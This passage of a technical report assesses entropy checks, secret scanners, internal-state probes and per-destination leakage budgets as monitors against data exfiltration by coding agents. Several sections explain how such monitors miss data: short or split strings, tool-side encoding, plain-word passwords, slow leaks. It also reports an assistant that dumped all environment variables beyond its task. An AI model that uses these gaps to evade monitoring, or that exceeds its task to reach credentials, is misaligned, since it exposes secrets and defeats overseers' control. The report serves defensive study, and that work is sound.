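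|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.32 | 4.04 | 3.36 |
| 32 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 3.61 |
| 40 | 5.32 | 4.78 | 3.70 |
| 100 | 5.92 | 5.47 | 3.89 |
| 1,000 | 6.00 | 5.95 | 3.99 |

Nearly all random Base64 strings of 40 characters, the length of an AWS secret access key, pass an entropy threshold of 4.5, but roughly a third of those with 32 characters fall below it.

Statisticians treat this as a problem of bias. The string is a small sample from whatever process produced it, and a small sample looks less even than the process really is. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a proof that the entropy of the observed shares is, on average, no higher than the true entropy. The shortfall is approximately (K − 1)/2N in natural-logarithm units, where K is the number of possible characters and N is the length of the string. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. In bits,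 the formula is

H corrected = H + (K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

For 40 random Base64 characters, the correction is 63 / (80 × 0.693), or 1.14 bits. It raises the average from 4.78 to 5.92, close to the true value of 6.

This works so well only because K is known. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives the version for an unknown alphabet, which counts only the characters that occur in the sample. A random string of 40 Base64 characters contains about 30 different ones, so the correction shrinks to 0.52 bits and the result is 5.30. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) also notes that a small sample may not include every category. More sophisticated estimators exist, and *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman--Yor Process* (2026) still uses Miller–Madow as a baseline for comparing them. According to *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation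 Problem?* (2015), Miller–Madow is unreliable when the sample is only a fixed multiple of the alphabet's size, because its worst-case error then doesn't approach zero as both grow.

A detector can mostly do without the correction. If a key and a file path have the same length and the same K, the formula adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The correction makes scores comparable across lengths, but a scanner can achieve that more simply by using a lower threshold for shorter strings. CredSweeper, a Samsung program that searches code for passwords and keys, requires 3.9 bits for a Base64 string of 20 characters, 4.4 for 32 characters and 5.0 for 60 or more. The first two values are a little below the random averages in the table.

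No correction to an entropy score can make up for how little data a short string contains. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) used length-corrected entropy scores to compare plain text with random data in Base64. The 95% confidence bands of the two overlapped below 100 bytes, so the paper puts the minimum for telling them apart reliably at 100 bytes, much longer than many passwords and keys.

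### Secret scanners

Programmers already use entropy to find keys left in source code by mistake. Hackaday's *trufflehog sniffs github for secret keys* (2017) describes how truffleHog, an early and influential scanner, searched a repository's entire history. SecurityWeek reports that truffleHog's developer, Dylan Ayrey, told users it scored the entropy of every run of more than 20 characters from the Base64 or hexadecimal alphabet.

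The thresholds usually associated with these tools are 4.5 bits for Base64 and 3.0 for hexadecimal. The documentation for tartufo, a scanner that grew out of truffleHog, lists both values, and Yelp's scanner *detect-secrets* uses them as defaults. Each is 75% of the maximum entropy for its alphabet, which is how tartufo's current code calculates them.

That percentage is much stricter for Base64 than for hexadecimal. A Base64 string of 21 or 22 characters passes truffleHog's length test but can't reach the entropy threshold of 4.5, so it can't be flagged. The hexadecimal threshold of 3.0 is below the average entropy of 20 random hexadecimal characters. Even a long string of random decimal digits exceeds it, since digits belong to the hexadecimal alphabet and the string's entropy approaches log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits.

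When users complained of false alarms, one of tartufo's developers admitted that nobody seemed to know why the default is 75%. sushantmimani (2022) reported in *Entropy scanning producing extra (incorrect) outputs* that the scanner flagged file paths such as `b/Standards-Best-Practices/Speed-of-Delivery/TEMPLATE`. The new version had added hyphens and underscores to its Base64 alphabet to cover a variant for web addresses, so it stopped splitting paths at these characters and scored much longer strings.

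This path has 53 characters and scores 4.52 bits, just over the threshold. Random Base64 of the same length averages 5.03 bits, so a threshold that rose with length could have let the path through. That wouldn't solve the problem in general, because the developer had found fragments of real file names that scored as high as real Amazon keys. Any threshold high enough to let those names through would also miss those keys.

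The developers also tried using character order, which entropy ignores. They counted how often each character came later or earlier in the alphabet than the one before it. These counts distinguished ABCDE from ACEDB, but in real code they were about the same for some harmless file names and some real keys.

Later scanners rely less on entropy. Gitleaks first searches for patterns typical of secrets and then filters the matches by entropy, with a cutoff of 3.5 bits for generic secrets (lookingatcomputer, *Rare Not Random*). *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compares nine scanners and attributes false positives partly to ineffective entropy calculation. *Introducing TruffleHog v3* (Ayrey, 2022) calls verification the most critical part of the rewritten scanner, which contacts the provider of a suspected key to check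 whether it works. A monitor that looks for stolen data mostly can't do this, because if an agent sends out encoded source code or customer records, there is no provider to contact.

### Data hidden in domain-name lookups

Network defenders face a problem closer to exfiltration. Before a program contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and the query can travel to a server that the domain's owner controls. Malware can therefore encode data in a name under an attacker's domain and look that name up. The attacker can then read the data from the query. Networks typically have to allow such lookups, and few operators watch them closely.

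Born and Gustafson (2010), in *Detecting DNS Tunnels Using Character Frequency Analysis*, compared the character frequencies of DNS tunnel queries with those of ordinary domain names. In the million most popular domain names, the letter e made up 10.1% of characters and the tenth most common letter 3.9%, much as in English. In a million names of ten random characters, each of the 37 permitted characters made up about 2.7%.

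They then sent a PDF file through three real tunnelling programs and examined 100 consecutive queries from each. The most common character made up between 4.2% and 5.0% of the characters, compared with 8.1% in about 5,000 ordinary subdomain lookups. The two most common characters in the tunnels were more frequent than expected by chance. Born and Gustafson attributed this to session numbers and counters that hardly changed between queries.

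Scoring many queries together avoids the short-string problem. A single name of ten characters can't score above log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, however random it is. A hundred such names contain 1,000 characters, enough to reduce the bias in the entropy estimate to about 0.03 bits. A monitor of coding agents can likewise combine everything that a session sends to one domain before scoring it.

Born and Gustafson compared frequency curves but didn't set an alarm threshold or measure false alarms. They also found that some ordinary lookups have unusual character frequencies. DNS servers often have names like ns1 and ns2, and n and s together made up 40% of the characters in those names, so a threshold that suits website names may not suit every kind of lookup.

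Later work added more features. *NgViz* (2010) compares sequences of characters in DNS traffic with a profile of legitimate traffic, which takes some account of their order. *Combating Malicious DNS Tunnel* (2016) splits each name at the dots and calculates the highest, lowest, average, median and variance of the parts' entropy. It also uses the share of digits and the length of the longest meaningful substring. The substring length helps because a long product name may have high entropy but usually contains a recognisable word.

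### A check for a coding agent

A check on an agent's output can combine these methods. Suppose an agent runs a command that sends a web request with a 400-character parameter in the URL.

1. The monitor extracts candidate strings from tool-call arguments, web addresses, domain names, commits and new files. In a commit, it needs only the lines the agent added. Since tool-call arguments don't show what a command produces once it is running, the monitor may also have to read the outgoing traffic before encryption. Here it extracts the 400-character parameter.

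2. It identifies the smallest alphabet that fits each string. Every hexadecimal string is also made up of valid Base64 characters, so a monitor that tried only Base64 would hold it to a threshold it can't reach. The code of *guardy 0.2.4*, another secret scanner, distinguishes hexadecimal, capitals with digits, and everything else, with alphabets of 16, 36 and 64 characters. The parameter in the example contains both upper-case and lower-case letters, so the monitor treats it as Base64.

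3. It sets aside strings below a minimum length, such as 20 characters for web parameters. It can still combine short strings with others sent to the same place, or charge them to a budget for encoded text.

4. It scores long strings in windows of equal length. With windows of 100 characters that start 50 characters apart, the parameter has seven. Windows matter most in large files, where 100 encoded characters among 10,000 ordinary ones barely change the overall score but always fill at least three quarters of some window. The drawback is that every window is another chance of a false alarm. A file of 10,000 characters has 199 windows, so if each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, up to 18% of harmless files would set one off.

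5. It tries to decode each string, whatever the score, and scans the result again. Leon, in *Secret Scanning Encoded and Archived Data*, describes how TruffleHog does this with Base64 and with archives such as zip files. Suppose the parameter decodes to a settings file with a database password in it. The password is much stronger evidence than any entropy score. A result that still looks random may be encrypted, compressed, or simply an image, so the monitor learns less. It also needs a limit on how many layers it will decode.

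6. It compares each score with a threshold for that kind of output and that window length. The operator can take the threshold from a high percentile of past harmless output, as with session caps, but separately for commits, web parameters and domain names. *TENET* (2026), a tool that examines small apps inside Telegram, goes further and sets a threshold for each kind of secret. On a scale from 0 to 1, it requires 0.65 for session tokens and private keys but only 0.2 for one class of encrypted data.

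In the example, the monitor would raise an alarm because of the password, even if none of the seven windows exceeded the threshold.

### Compressibility

A related test is to compress the output and see how much smaller it gets. Compression programs shorten repeated passages as well as common characters, so they detect some patterns that character entropy misses. If a file repeats the 64 characters of the Base64 alphabet ten times, its entropy is exactly 6 bits per character, the same as for perfectly random Base64, but a compression program shrinks the file to a small fraction of its size.

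Random data encoded in Base64 uses eight bits of storage for every six bits of content, so on average it can't be compressed below 75% of its length. For hexadecimal the limit is 50%. Long English prose commonly shrinks to less than half its size, and source code often shrinks further, so compression distinguishes prose and code more clearly from Base64 than from hexadecimal.

Compression works poorly on short strings because they contain little repetition and the compressed file includes a header that can cancel out any saving. It also fails on patterns that aren't repetitions. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes an entropy rule that falsely flagged a constant listing the characters allowed unescaped in web addresses. That list has 66 characters, each appearing once, so as a single string it scores log₂ 66 = 6.04 bits, above the maximum for Base64.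 A person recognises the alphabet immediately, but an ordinary compression program finds no repetition in it.

### Token entropy and perplexity

Research on language models also uses the word entropy, but for a different quantity, which is how uncertain the model is before it writes the next token. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Shannon's formula, applied to those probabilities, gives the token entropy. If the model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each, the token entropy is 1.5 bits.

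Perplexity measures how surprising a finished text is to a model. For N tokens to which the model gave probabilities q₁ to q_N,

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σ log₂ qᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens in a text. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token had been chosen from four equally likely options.

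Token entropy and perplexity can disagree completely with character entropy. When an agent copies a long random identifier from a file it has just read, the character entropy is high, but token entropy and perplexity are low because the model can predict nearly every token from the copy in its context. A strange sentence in plain English has ordinary character entropy but high perplexity. Perplexity also depends on which model scores the text and what is in that model's context, whereas character entropy depends only on the string. An outside monitor can calculate perplexity with its own model, but to calculate the agent's token entropy it needs the probabilities from the agent's model, which the provider may not supply.

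A simpler measure, token efficiency, uses only a model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Tokenizers have single tokens for common words but split unfamiliar strings into many small pieces. lookingatcomputer divides a string's length by its number of tokens and treats a result below 2.5 as suspicious. The password `mcjrx4` has six different characters, so its entropy is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, too low for most scanners to flag. But it splits into four tokens, so its token efficiency is 6/4 = 1.5. In a test on labelled strings from real repositories, token efficiency did better than character entropy, though it misses passwords made of ordinary words.

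Some studies calculate entropy over whole answers. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) took five completions from a model at each step of its reasoning and measured how much the answers varied. If three completions give one answer and two give another, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The Miller–Madow correction matters here too because there are only five samples, and it adds 0.14 bits when there are two different answers.

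## How reliable is high entropy as a sign of exfiltration?

High character entropy is an unreliable sign of exfiltration in software projects. Ordinary files are full of random-looking strings such as hashes and encoded data, which cause false alarms. Much of what an attacker might want, including source code and simple passwords, doesn't look random, so an entropy check can miss it.

### Random-looking strings in ordinary projects

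Git identifies every commit by a hash of 40 hexadecimal characters. These hashes score well above the usual hexadecimal threshold of 3.0, so an entropy scanner flags practically every one. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because a commit hash has the same character statistics as a random 40-character hexadecimal key.

Lock files contain even more such strings. A lock file records the exact version of every package a project depends on, usually with a checksum so the installer can detect tampering. In JavaScript projects, the checksum is typically a 512-bit hash in Base64, which has 86 characters and averages about 5.4 bits of entropy per character. If an agent adds a framework that brings in 300 other packages, its commit will contain about 300 strings far above the Base64 threshold of 4.5.

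Other ordinary content looks random for different reasons. A monitor can often recognise it, but usually by some means other than entropy.

| Content | Why it looks random | How a monitor could recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit IDs | They are hashes | Look the ID up in the repository |
| Lock-file checksums | They are hashes | Compare them with the package registry |
| Certificates | Binary data in Base64 | Parse them and check that no private key is included |
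| Images embedded in code | Compressed data in Base64 | Decode them and open the result |
| Minified code and other build output | No spaces, shortened names, hashes in file names | Rebuild from the source and compare |
| Test data | Fake keys that imitate real ones | Keep a list of known test values |

These checks take more work than calculating an entropy score, and some are only partial. For example, an image that opens normally can still contain hidden data.

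Test data is a particular problem with coding agents because they write a lot of tests. Sonar's *secrets scanning*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, attributes most of the scanner's false positives to test values that look like real keys from a provider, though the scanner ignores obvious fakes. Sonar keeps the scanner sensitive because it considers a missed key much worse than a false alarm. It publishes no error rates.

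Build output has caused false alarms in at least one comparison of scanners. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on production web applications that contained 194 known credentials. A person reviewed every other string the scanners reported, and the false alarms included build fingerprints and the hashes that build tools put in file names. SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. Titus had a precision of 78.4% but a recall of only 20.6%, which is consistent with 40 credentials found and 11 false alarms. The study's own scanner did better than both, but its developers also ran the comparison.

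### How precise are secret scanners?

The most detailed comparison of scanners on repositories is still the one by Basak and colleagues, although it used versions from 2022 and 2023. They ran nine scanners on the 818 public repositories in SecretBench. The benchmark's creators had searched these repositories for possible secrets with 761 text patterns and labelled the results by hand. Of the 97,479 candidate strings, 15,084 were real secrets. One category, random strings and identifiers such as commit IDs, had 66,690 candidates, and fewer than 1% of them were real.

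In the table, alerts per repository and precision come from the published counts. Recall is the share of distinct secrets that a scanner found at least once somewhere in the right repository.

| Scanner | Alerts per repository | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Secret Scanner | 2 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 56 | 46% | 88% |
| Commercial X (name withheld) | 106 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 204 | 19% | 46% |
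| TruffleHog | 111 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 116 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 222 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 509 | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,892 | 0.3% | 67% |

TruffleHog, run with its entropy option on, raised about 111 alerts per repository, and 94% of them were false. Three out of four alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed nearly two thirds of the secrets.

None of these figures is a false positive rate, because the study didn't count the harmless strings that each scanner correctly ignored. The scanners would probably be less precise on an agent's commits, where secrets are rarer. SecretBench's repositories contained an average of 18 secrets each, because the benchmark included only repositories where its search patterns had found a match. However, the scoring may have understated the scanners' precision, because it counted any real secret missing from the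 benchmark's list as a false alarm.

The study also can't show how much of the problem is due to entropy. Basak and colleagues inspected 50 false alarms from each scanner and blamed both entropy and overly general patterns, such as one that treats any string ending in "key" or "token" as a secret. They don't report how many false alarms each caused.

One of the paper's examples shows why adjusting the entropy threshold has limited value. A key-like string of 47 characters, most of them digits, scores 4.12 bits, while the dummy value `ThisIsAReallyLongString` scores 4.09. (The paper seems to have swapped the two scores, so they are reversed here.) A threshold of 4.5 misses the key, and a threshold of 4.0 flags both strings. Raising the threshold with length helps with some file paths but makes this pair harder to separate, because the dummy value's score is close to the maximum of 4.52 for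 its 23 characters, while a string of 47 characters could reach 5.55.

### Encrypted or just compressed?

For binary files, detectors usually measure entropy per byte, which is at most 8 bits. Encrypted data comes close to that maximum, but so does compressed data, because compression removes the repeated patterns that would lower the score. Zip archives, photographs and office documents are all compressed. *EnCoD* (De Gaspari, Hitaj et al., 2020) points out that this makes entropy an inaccurate test for encryption.

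*Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) reports that a neural network trained to tell compressed data from encrypted data was right 86% of the time on 512-byte fragments. Accuracy rose with fragment size, to as much as 94% for zip and gzip data and as much as 100% for some formats, such as PDF and JPEG, at 8 KB.

These results show that a trained classifier can distinguish compressed data from encrypted data, given enough data. But a domain name can hold at most 253 characters, so a monitor of domain lookups would have to join many queries to get the 512 bytes such a classifier needs.

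Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished encrypted files from compressed ones wouldn't show whether someone was stealing data. An attacker may send source code in an unencrypted zip file, and some teams deliberately keep encrypted settings files in their repositories. The distinction is most useful where compressed files are common and encrypted ones have no legitimate use, such as in a folder of product photographs.

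### What a frequency count leaves out

Entropy checks can miss stolen text because entropy depends only on how often each character occurs. If the text is sent unchanged, it scores the same as other text of its kind, so a customer list looks like any list of names and proprietary source code looks like any other source code. Reordering the characters doesn't change the score, and neither does replacing each character throughout with its own substitute. Entropy also doesn't measure meaning, so two sentences with similar letter frequencies get similar scores even if one reveals a trade secret.

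Encoded data doesn't always score higher than ordinary text. At 100 characters, lower-case English and random hexadecimal both average about 3.9 bits per character, so a threshold high enough to allow the English will also allow the hexadecimal. A monitor can still detect the hexadecimal by its small alphabet and lack of spaces, but these checks don't measure entropy.

Passwords that people choose are often too short and too regular for an entropy check to catch. For example, `summer2024` has an entropy of 2.92 bits per character, below Gitleaks' cutoff of 3.5 for generic secrets, so the scanner could discard it even after a pattern matched it.

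*AssetHarvester* (2024) attributes the low recall of nine existing scanners, under 41% in its test, to this kind of filtering and to missing rules. Its own tool ignores entropy and finds database passwords by tracing which values a program passes to the functions that open a database connection. The tool had 92% precision and 90% recall. The comparison comes from the tool's own developers, and the method only works where the monitor can see the code that uses the password. Still, it shows that how a program uses a string can reveal more than the string's characters.

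A scanner's overall recall also doesn't always show how well it finds passwords. Of the 4,457 distinct secrets in SecretBench, 2,800 were private keys, which normally begin with a standard header line and are easy to find without entropy. Gitleaks found 99% of them. Excluding the private keys lowers its recall from 88% to 69%, and TruffleHog's from 52% to 41%. The benchmark had only 60 distinct passwords, of which Gitleaks found 51 and TruffleHog 10.

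### Passwords in saved commands

Gitleaks did well on those 60 passwords, but SecretBench contains only secrets that were first found by matching text patterns. Research by the security company Apiiro in November 2026 gives an idea of what happens with passwords inside an agent's commands.

When Claude Code asks permission to run a shell command, the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code may then save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file in the project folder. The file is supposed to stay on the developer's machine. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 of these files publicly available on GitHub, and 1,122 contained at least one secret.

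Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed 215 files, nearly one in five, so at least one scanner flagged the other 907 (81%). Both scanners flagged only 300 of the same files, which made running the second one worthwhile.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, whereas a password typed into a command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". Apiiro found that both scanners missed most of these passwords. This finding doesn't apply to every secret in the files, many of which were keys in a recognisable format.

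The figures count files, so they don't give the recall for individual secrets. If a scanner found one key in a file and missed two passwords, the file would still count as detected. Apiiro also didn't test whether the secrets worked, although one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. According to menow.fr's *Claude Code*, Apiiro identified secrets by their format and context. Some may therefore have been dummy values, and the total leaves out any secrets that Apiiro's own method missed. The figures also don't measure entropy by itself, because both scanners rely heavily on patterns.

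These leaks were accidents, but the agent's commits were often involved. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that in 539 of the 1,105 affected projects, a commit co-authored by Claude had changed the file. A monitor that scanned the agent's commits would have scanned changes to those files, but with an entropy threshold alone it would still have missed most passwords made of ordinary words.

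A rule based on position would probably do better here. Commands usually have a particular option or variable name just before the password, so a monitor can flag whatever comes next, even if it is an ordinary word. But if an agent puts the same word in the middle of a message, without the rest of the command, neither its position nor its entropy identifies it as a password.

### Comparing the output with the model's internal states

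The experiment in *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing entropy on an agent's output. It compares statistics of the finished text with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states (the numbers the model computes for each token as it writes).

To train the probe, the researchers had models answer harmless questions. In one example from each pair, the model also had to encode a given string with one of nine methods and add it to the answer. Some methods produce obviously strange text, such as hexadecimal, while others hide the string in fluent sentences. The researchers trained the probe on eight methods and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each method in turn.

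The probe scores each token from 0 to 1, and the monitor uses the highest average over any five consecutive tokens, so a short encoded string can stand out even in a long answer.

A second test, using more realistic attacks, compared the outputs from 1,266 prompt injections with 1,050 harmless responses to general instructions. Each injection told the model to encode data in one of eight ways, including Base64 and hexadecimal. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters.

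| Detector | Controlled samples | Realistic injections |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of internal states | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| Same model reading the finished text | 0.903 | not given |
| Separate text classifier | 0.846 | not given |
| Six surface features together | 0.816 | not given |
| Share of digits | not given | 0.874 |
| Perplexity | not given | 0.518 |

The six surface features are length, character entropy, and the shares of letters, digits, capitals and special characters. Together they contain useful information, but the result doesn't show how much of it comes from entropy. In the injection test, the share of digits was the best single statistic, so entropy, if it was tested, scored no higher than 0.874.

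The share of digits probably did well because several of the encodings turn letters into numbers, which are uncommon in answers to general questions. Code, version numbers and hashes contain many digits, so the measure would work less well for a coding agent. Perplexity was barely better than guessing, possibly because a short encoded key hardly changes the average over a whole answer.

The separate text classifier's performance depended heavily on the encoding. Its average AUROC was 0.846, but it scored 0.295 on one method it hadn't seen in training. That is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so on that method it tended to rate harmless answers as more suspicious than those with hidden data.

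#### What happened with an agent

Revankar and colleagues also tested the monitor on 81 attacks and 45 harmless tasks, using an agent that could use the web, run code, send email, handle files and call outside services. The AUROC was 0.918 (95% confidence interval 0.857 to 0.957). They compare this with 0.518 for checks that see only the output, but that figure is for perplexity in the injection test. Counting digits in the same test scored 0.874, so the comparison makes output checks look worse than they were.

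The probe's readings while the model was writing had an AUROC of only 0.677 in this test. In 43 of the attacks, the model was supposed to have a tool do the encoding, for example by running a short program. In those cases the model never writes the encoded text, so the probe has nothing to detect. Most of the final score came from a second reading, taken just before the model starts to answer, which reflects whether the model is about to encode the text itself or have a tool do it.

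A coding agent normally passes work to tools, so it would usually encode data by running a command. It also runs commands all day for harmless reasons, and a test with 45 harmless tasks isn't enough to show whether the second reading could distinguish these encoding commands from harmless ones. An entropy check on outgoing traffic may have an advantage here because it examines the encoded string wherever it was produced.

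The researchers gave three models 46 harmless tasks related to encoding, such as explaining Base64 or writing code with an encoding library. The false positive rate was 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.8% for Mistral-7B and 100% for Phi-3.5. With so few tasks, the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Mistral-7B's rate fell below 5% when they included 200 explanations of encodings among the harmless examples used to set the threshold. They think Phi-3.5 would need retraining or a different type of classifier.

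The monitor raised no false alarms on another 1,489 harmless responses, none of which involved encoding. Programmers routinely ask for code to encode and decode data, so the 46 tasks are more relevant to coding agents. Revankar and colleagues warn that a threshold set on general questions won't work for a coding assistant without recalibration.

The study tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The probe also requires access to the model's internal states. A company that runs its own models has this access, but operators who use a commercial model over the internet normally don't and have to rely on the output.

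The study doesn't test an entropy threshold by itself, and its data don't come from real coding sessions. The scanner comparisons use real code, but they test entropy combined with patterns and don't cover an agent's network traffic. So none of these studies measures the false positive rate or recall of an entropy threshold on real coding-agent traffic.

### Which channels suit the check?

Without such a measurement, an operator has to judge each channel by what it normally carries. An entropy check works best where ordinary content is short, regular and rarely includes random-looking strings. These ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not test results.

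| Channel | Normal content | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Words and abbreviations, with some random-looking server names | Good, if the monitor combines lookups under one domain |
| Web-address parameters | Search terms, page numbers, versions | Good, apart from fields that always hold a token |
| Commit messages and branch names | Prose, ticket numbers, the occasional commit ID | Good |
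| Shell commands | Paths, options, sometimes passwords | Mixed; position is a better guide to passwords |
| Source files | Code, test data, embedded images | Poor |
| Lock files and build output | Large numbers of hashes | Very poor |
| Archives and photographs | Compressed data | Almost none |
| Requests to the model's provider | The whole history, including any of the above | Poor |

In commit messages, the entropy gap between normal and encoded text can be wide. At 100 characters, random Base64 averages about 1.6 bits per character more than lower-case prose, so a threshold of 4.8 bits per character would be well separated from both averages. The monitor would need another rule for hexadecimal, such as flagging any run of 20 or more hexadecimal characters unless it matches the ID of a commit in the repository. The exception is needed because messages that undo an earlier commit often contain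 its full ID.

Fields with a fixed purpose are even easier to check. If a parameter normally contains a page number, 200 letters and digits are suspicious whatever their entropy. An operator can often catch such values by limiting the field's length or permitted characters, which also catches ordinary text in a numeric field. Entropy is more useful in fields that allow free text, where these limits would block legitimate requests.

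Web addresses need some exceptions. Download links often include a long random signature that proves the user has permission, and many services put session tokens in their addresses. The monitor can exempt a single field at a particular service, so that the service's other fields are still checked. If the exempted field has a standard length, the monitor can at least check that the length hasn't changed.

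Entropy can still help a monitor choose which strings in source files to examine first, but whether it flags them should depend on what they contain once decoded. The monitor should still run its other rules on low-scoring strings, which may include passwords.

It makes more sense to reproduce lock files and build output than to score their entropy. A separate job can download the packages listed in a lock file and compare their checksums, or rebuild the program from the same source. A checksum that matches the registry's is legitimate, however random it looks, but a mismatch needs an explanation. This works well for lock files. Build output is harder to check because many build tools insert the date or other details that change each time, so two harmless builds of the same source may differ.

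## Can a monitor catch secrets that leave slowly or unencoded?

An entropy check only catches data that looks random, and a cap on bytes sent only catches large transfers. Both often miss stolen credentials, which can be ordinary text and are nearly always tiny. A random 160-bit access key takes up 20 bytes, while a 100-megabyte repository is five million times larger.

| Data | Size | Calls of one kilobyte | Time at one bit per minute |
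|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | 20 bytes | 1 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| File of passwords | 2 kilobytes | 2 | 11 days |
| Customer list | 1 megabyte | 1,000 | 15 years |
| Repository | 100 megabytes | 100,000 | 1,500 years |

Suppose an operator limits each session to 500 outgoing calls of one kilobyte, or 500 kilobytes in total. That is 0.5% of the 100-megabyte repository, but enough for 25,000 keys of 20 bytes each. The limit does hinder bulk theft, because copying the whole repository would take 200 sessions, or perhaps 50 if the attacker compresses it first. Blocking a single key would require a limit below 20 bytes per session, which is too low even for the 23-byte commit message `fix failing date parser`.

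A stolen key can also make the volume limit irrelevant. If the key gives access to the server that hosts the repository, the thief can download everything from there, and none of that traffic passes through the agent.

### Ten ordinary sessions

In November 2026 the security company NordLayer described a password leak that involved no attacker. According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time sent its contents to an outside AI service.

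This requires no encoding, because the harness already sends in plain text everything the agent reads to the model. A network allowlist would have to permit the traffic, because the agent can't work without the server it goes to. A configuration file is usually a few kilobytes, which is small compared with the rest of the history.

None of the ten sessions needs to look unusual either. The project's own instructions called for opening the file, so a detector with a baseline built from past sessions on that project would soon treat opening it as routine.

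One other session did depart from the routine. The configuration file was missing from a fresh copy of the project, so the assistant retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. These contained more passwords. A baseline of commands would have been more likely to flag this step. The assistant admitted the mistake and recommended replacing the exposed credentials, which the web assistant in the "Silent Egress" experiment usually did not do.

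NordLayer, which sells security software, found the case with its own monitoring product, and TechRadar cites no independent confirmation. The report doesn't mention any misuse of the passwords. The harm from the leak depends on what the AI service stores and who can read it.

The operator could have caught this leak with a much simpler check. A company knows its own passwords, so a monitor can search outgoing text for those exact values, even if they look ordinary. The search has to happen before encryption, and it doesn't suit very short or common passwords, which would match harmless text. The search also misses a secret whose characters have been changed, unless the monitor can decode the text first. But in the NordLayer case, it would probably have raised an alarm in the first session, and the company could have moved the GitLab token to a separate file.

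Sometimes a secret leaves long after the agent handled it. The Claude Code settings files that Apiiro found on GitHub had stored passwords from approved commands, which leaked only when someone later published the project. Cybernews reports that Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, deployment notes and the memory files that agents keep between sessions. A monitor that checks only the session in which the agent used the password has no public transfer to detect. One that checks only the later commit has to recognise the password without a record of where it came from.

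For this file, the name is a better signal than the contents. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* recommends a rule that blocks new files with that name from being added to a repository. The rule doesn't stop changes to a copy already in the repository. A rule set for a group applies only to projects created afterwards, so each older project needs its own. The rule also doesn't detect passwords in notes or transcripts, but GitLab offers a separate content scan for those.

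### A budget for each destination

For encoded data that leaves in small pieces, a monitor can keep a running total of how much each destination may have received. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes such a leakage ledger, which works like a token bucket whose permits are bits of possible hidden data.

The first stages remove invisible characters from an agent's outgoing message, replace look-alike letters and block recognisable credentials. A scanner then looks for encoded strings and estimates the most data each could carry, which is 6n bits for a string of n Base64 characters. The monitor subtracts this amount from the destination's budget, which refills at a set rate. Once the budget is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

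Suppose a destination starts with a budget of 2,400 bits and regains 240 an hour. A 40-character AWS key uses 240 bits, whether the agent sends it whole or in four ten-character pieces, provided that the scanner recognises the pieces as encoded. The ledger has an advantage here because an entropy threshold of 4.5 could never flag ten-character strings.

But the budget is large compared with a key. Over the first day it allows up to 2,400 + 24 × 240 = 8,160 bits, or 34 keys. With a starting budget of 120 bits and a refill of 4 an hour, the agent would need 30 hours to send a whole key. A refilling budget limits the rate of a leak but not its total size. Without refills, legitimate strings would eventually use up the budget and block ordinary work.

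Coding agents would run into this problem quickly. At 4 bits per hexadecimal character, a commit ID would use 160 bits, more than the smaller budget can ever hold. The 300 lock-file checksums in the earlier example would use 154,800 bits, as much as 645 AWS keys. The ledger needs the same exemptions for verified hashes as an entropy check.

Budgets per destination also add up, so an operator who wants to limit the total an agent sends to five destinations needs another ledger that covers all five.

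Metere tested the monitor by hiding random bits in messages and measuring how much a receiver who knew the method could recover. In the default setting, the monitor flagged the Base64 message in every trial but never blocked it, and the receiver recovered everything. When every stage was set to enforce, the receiver did no better than chance.

By default, the entropy scanner only records its findings and lets the messages through. Metere advises operators to observe their normal traffic before they turn on blocking for a destination, since a strict monitor would also interfere with the long code blocks and attached data files that coding agents routinely send. An operator who never changes the setting therefore gets a record of the leak, but no protection unless somebody reads the record in time.

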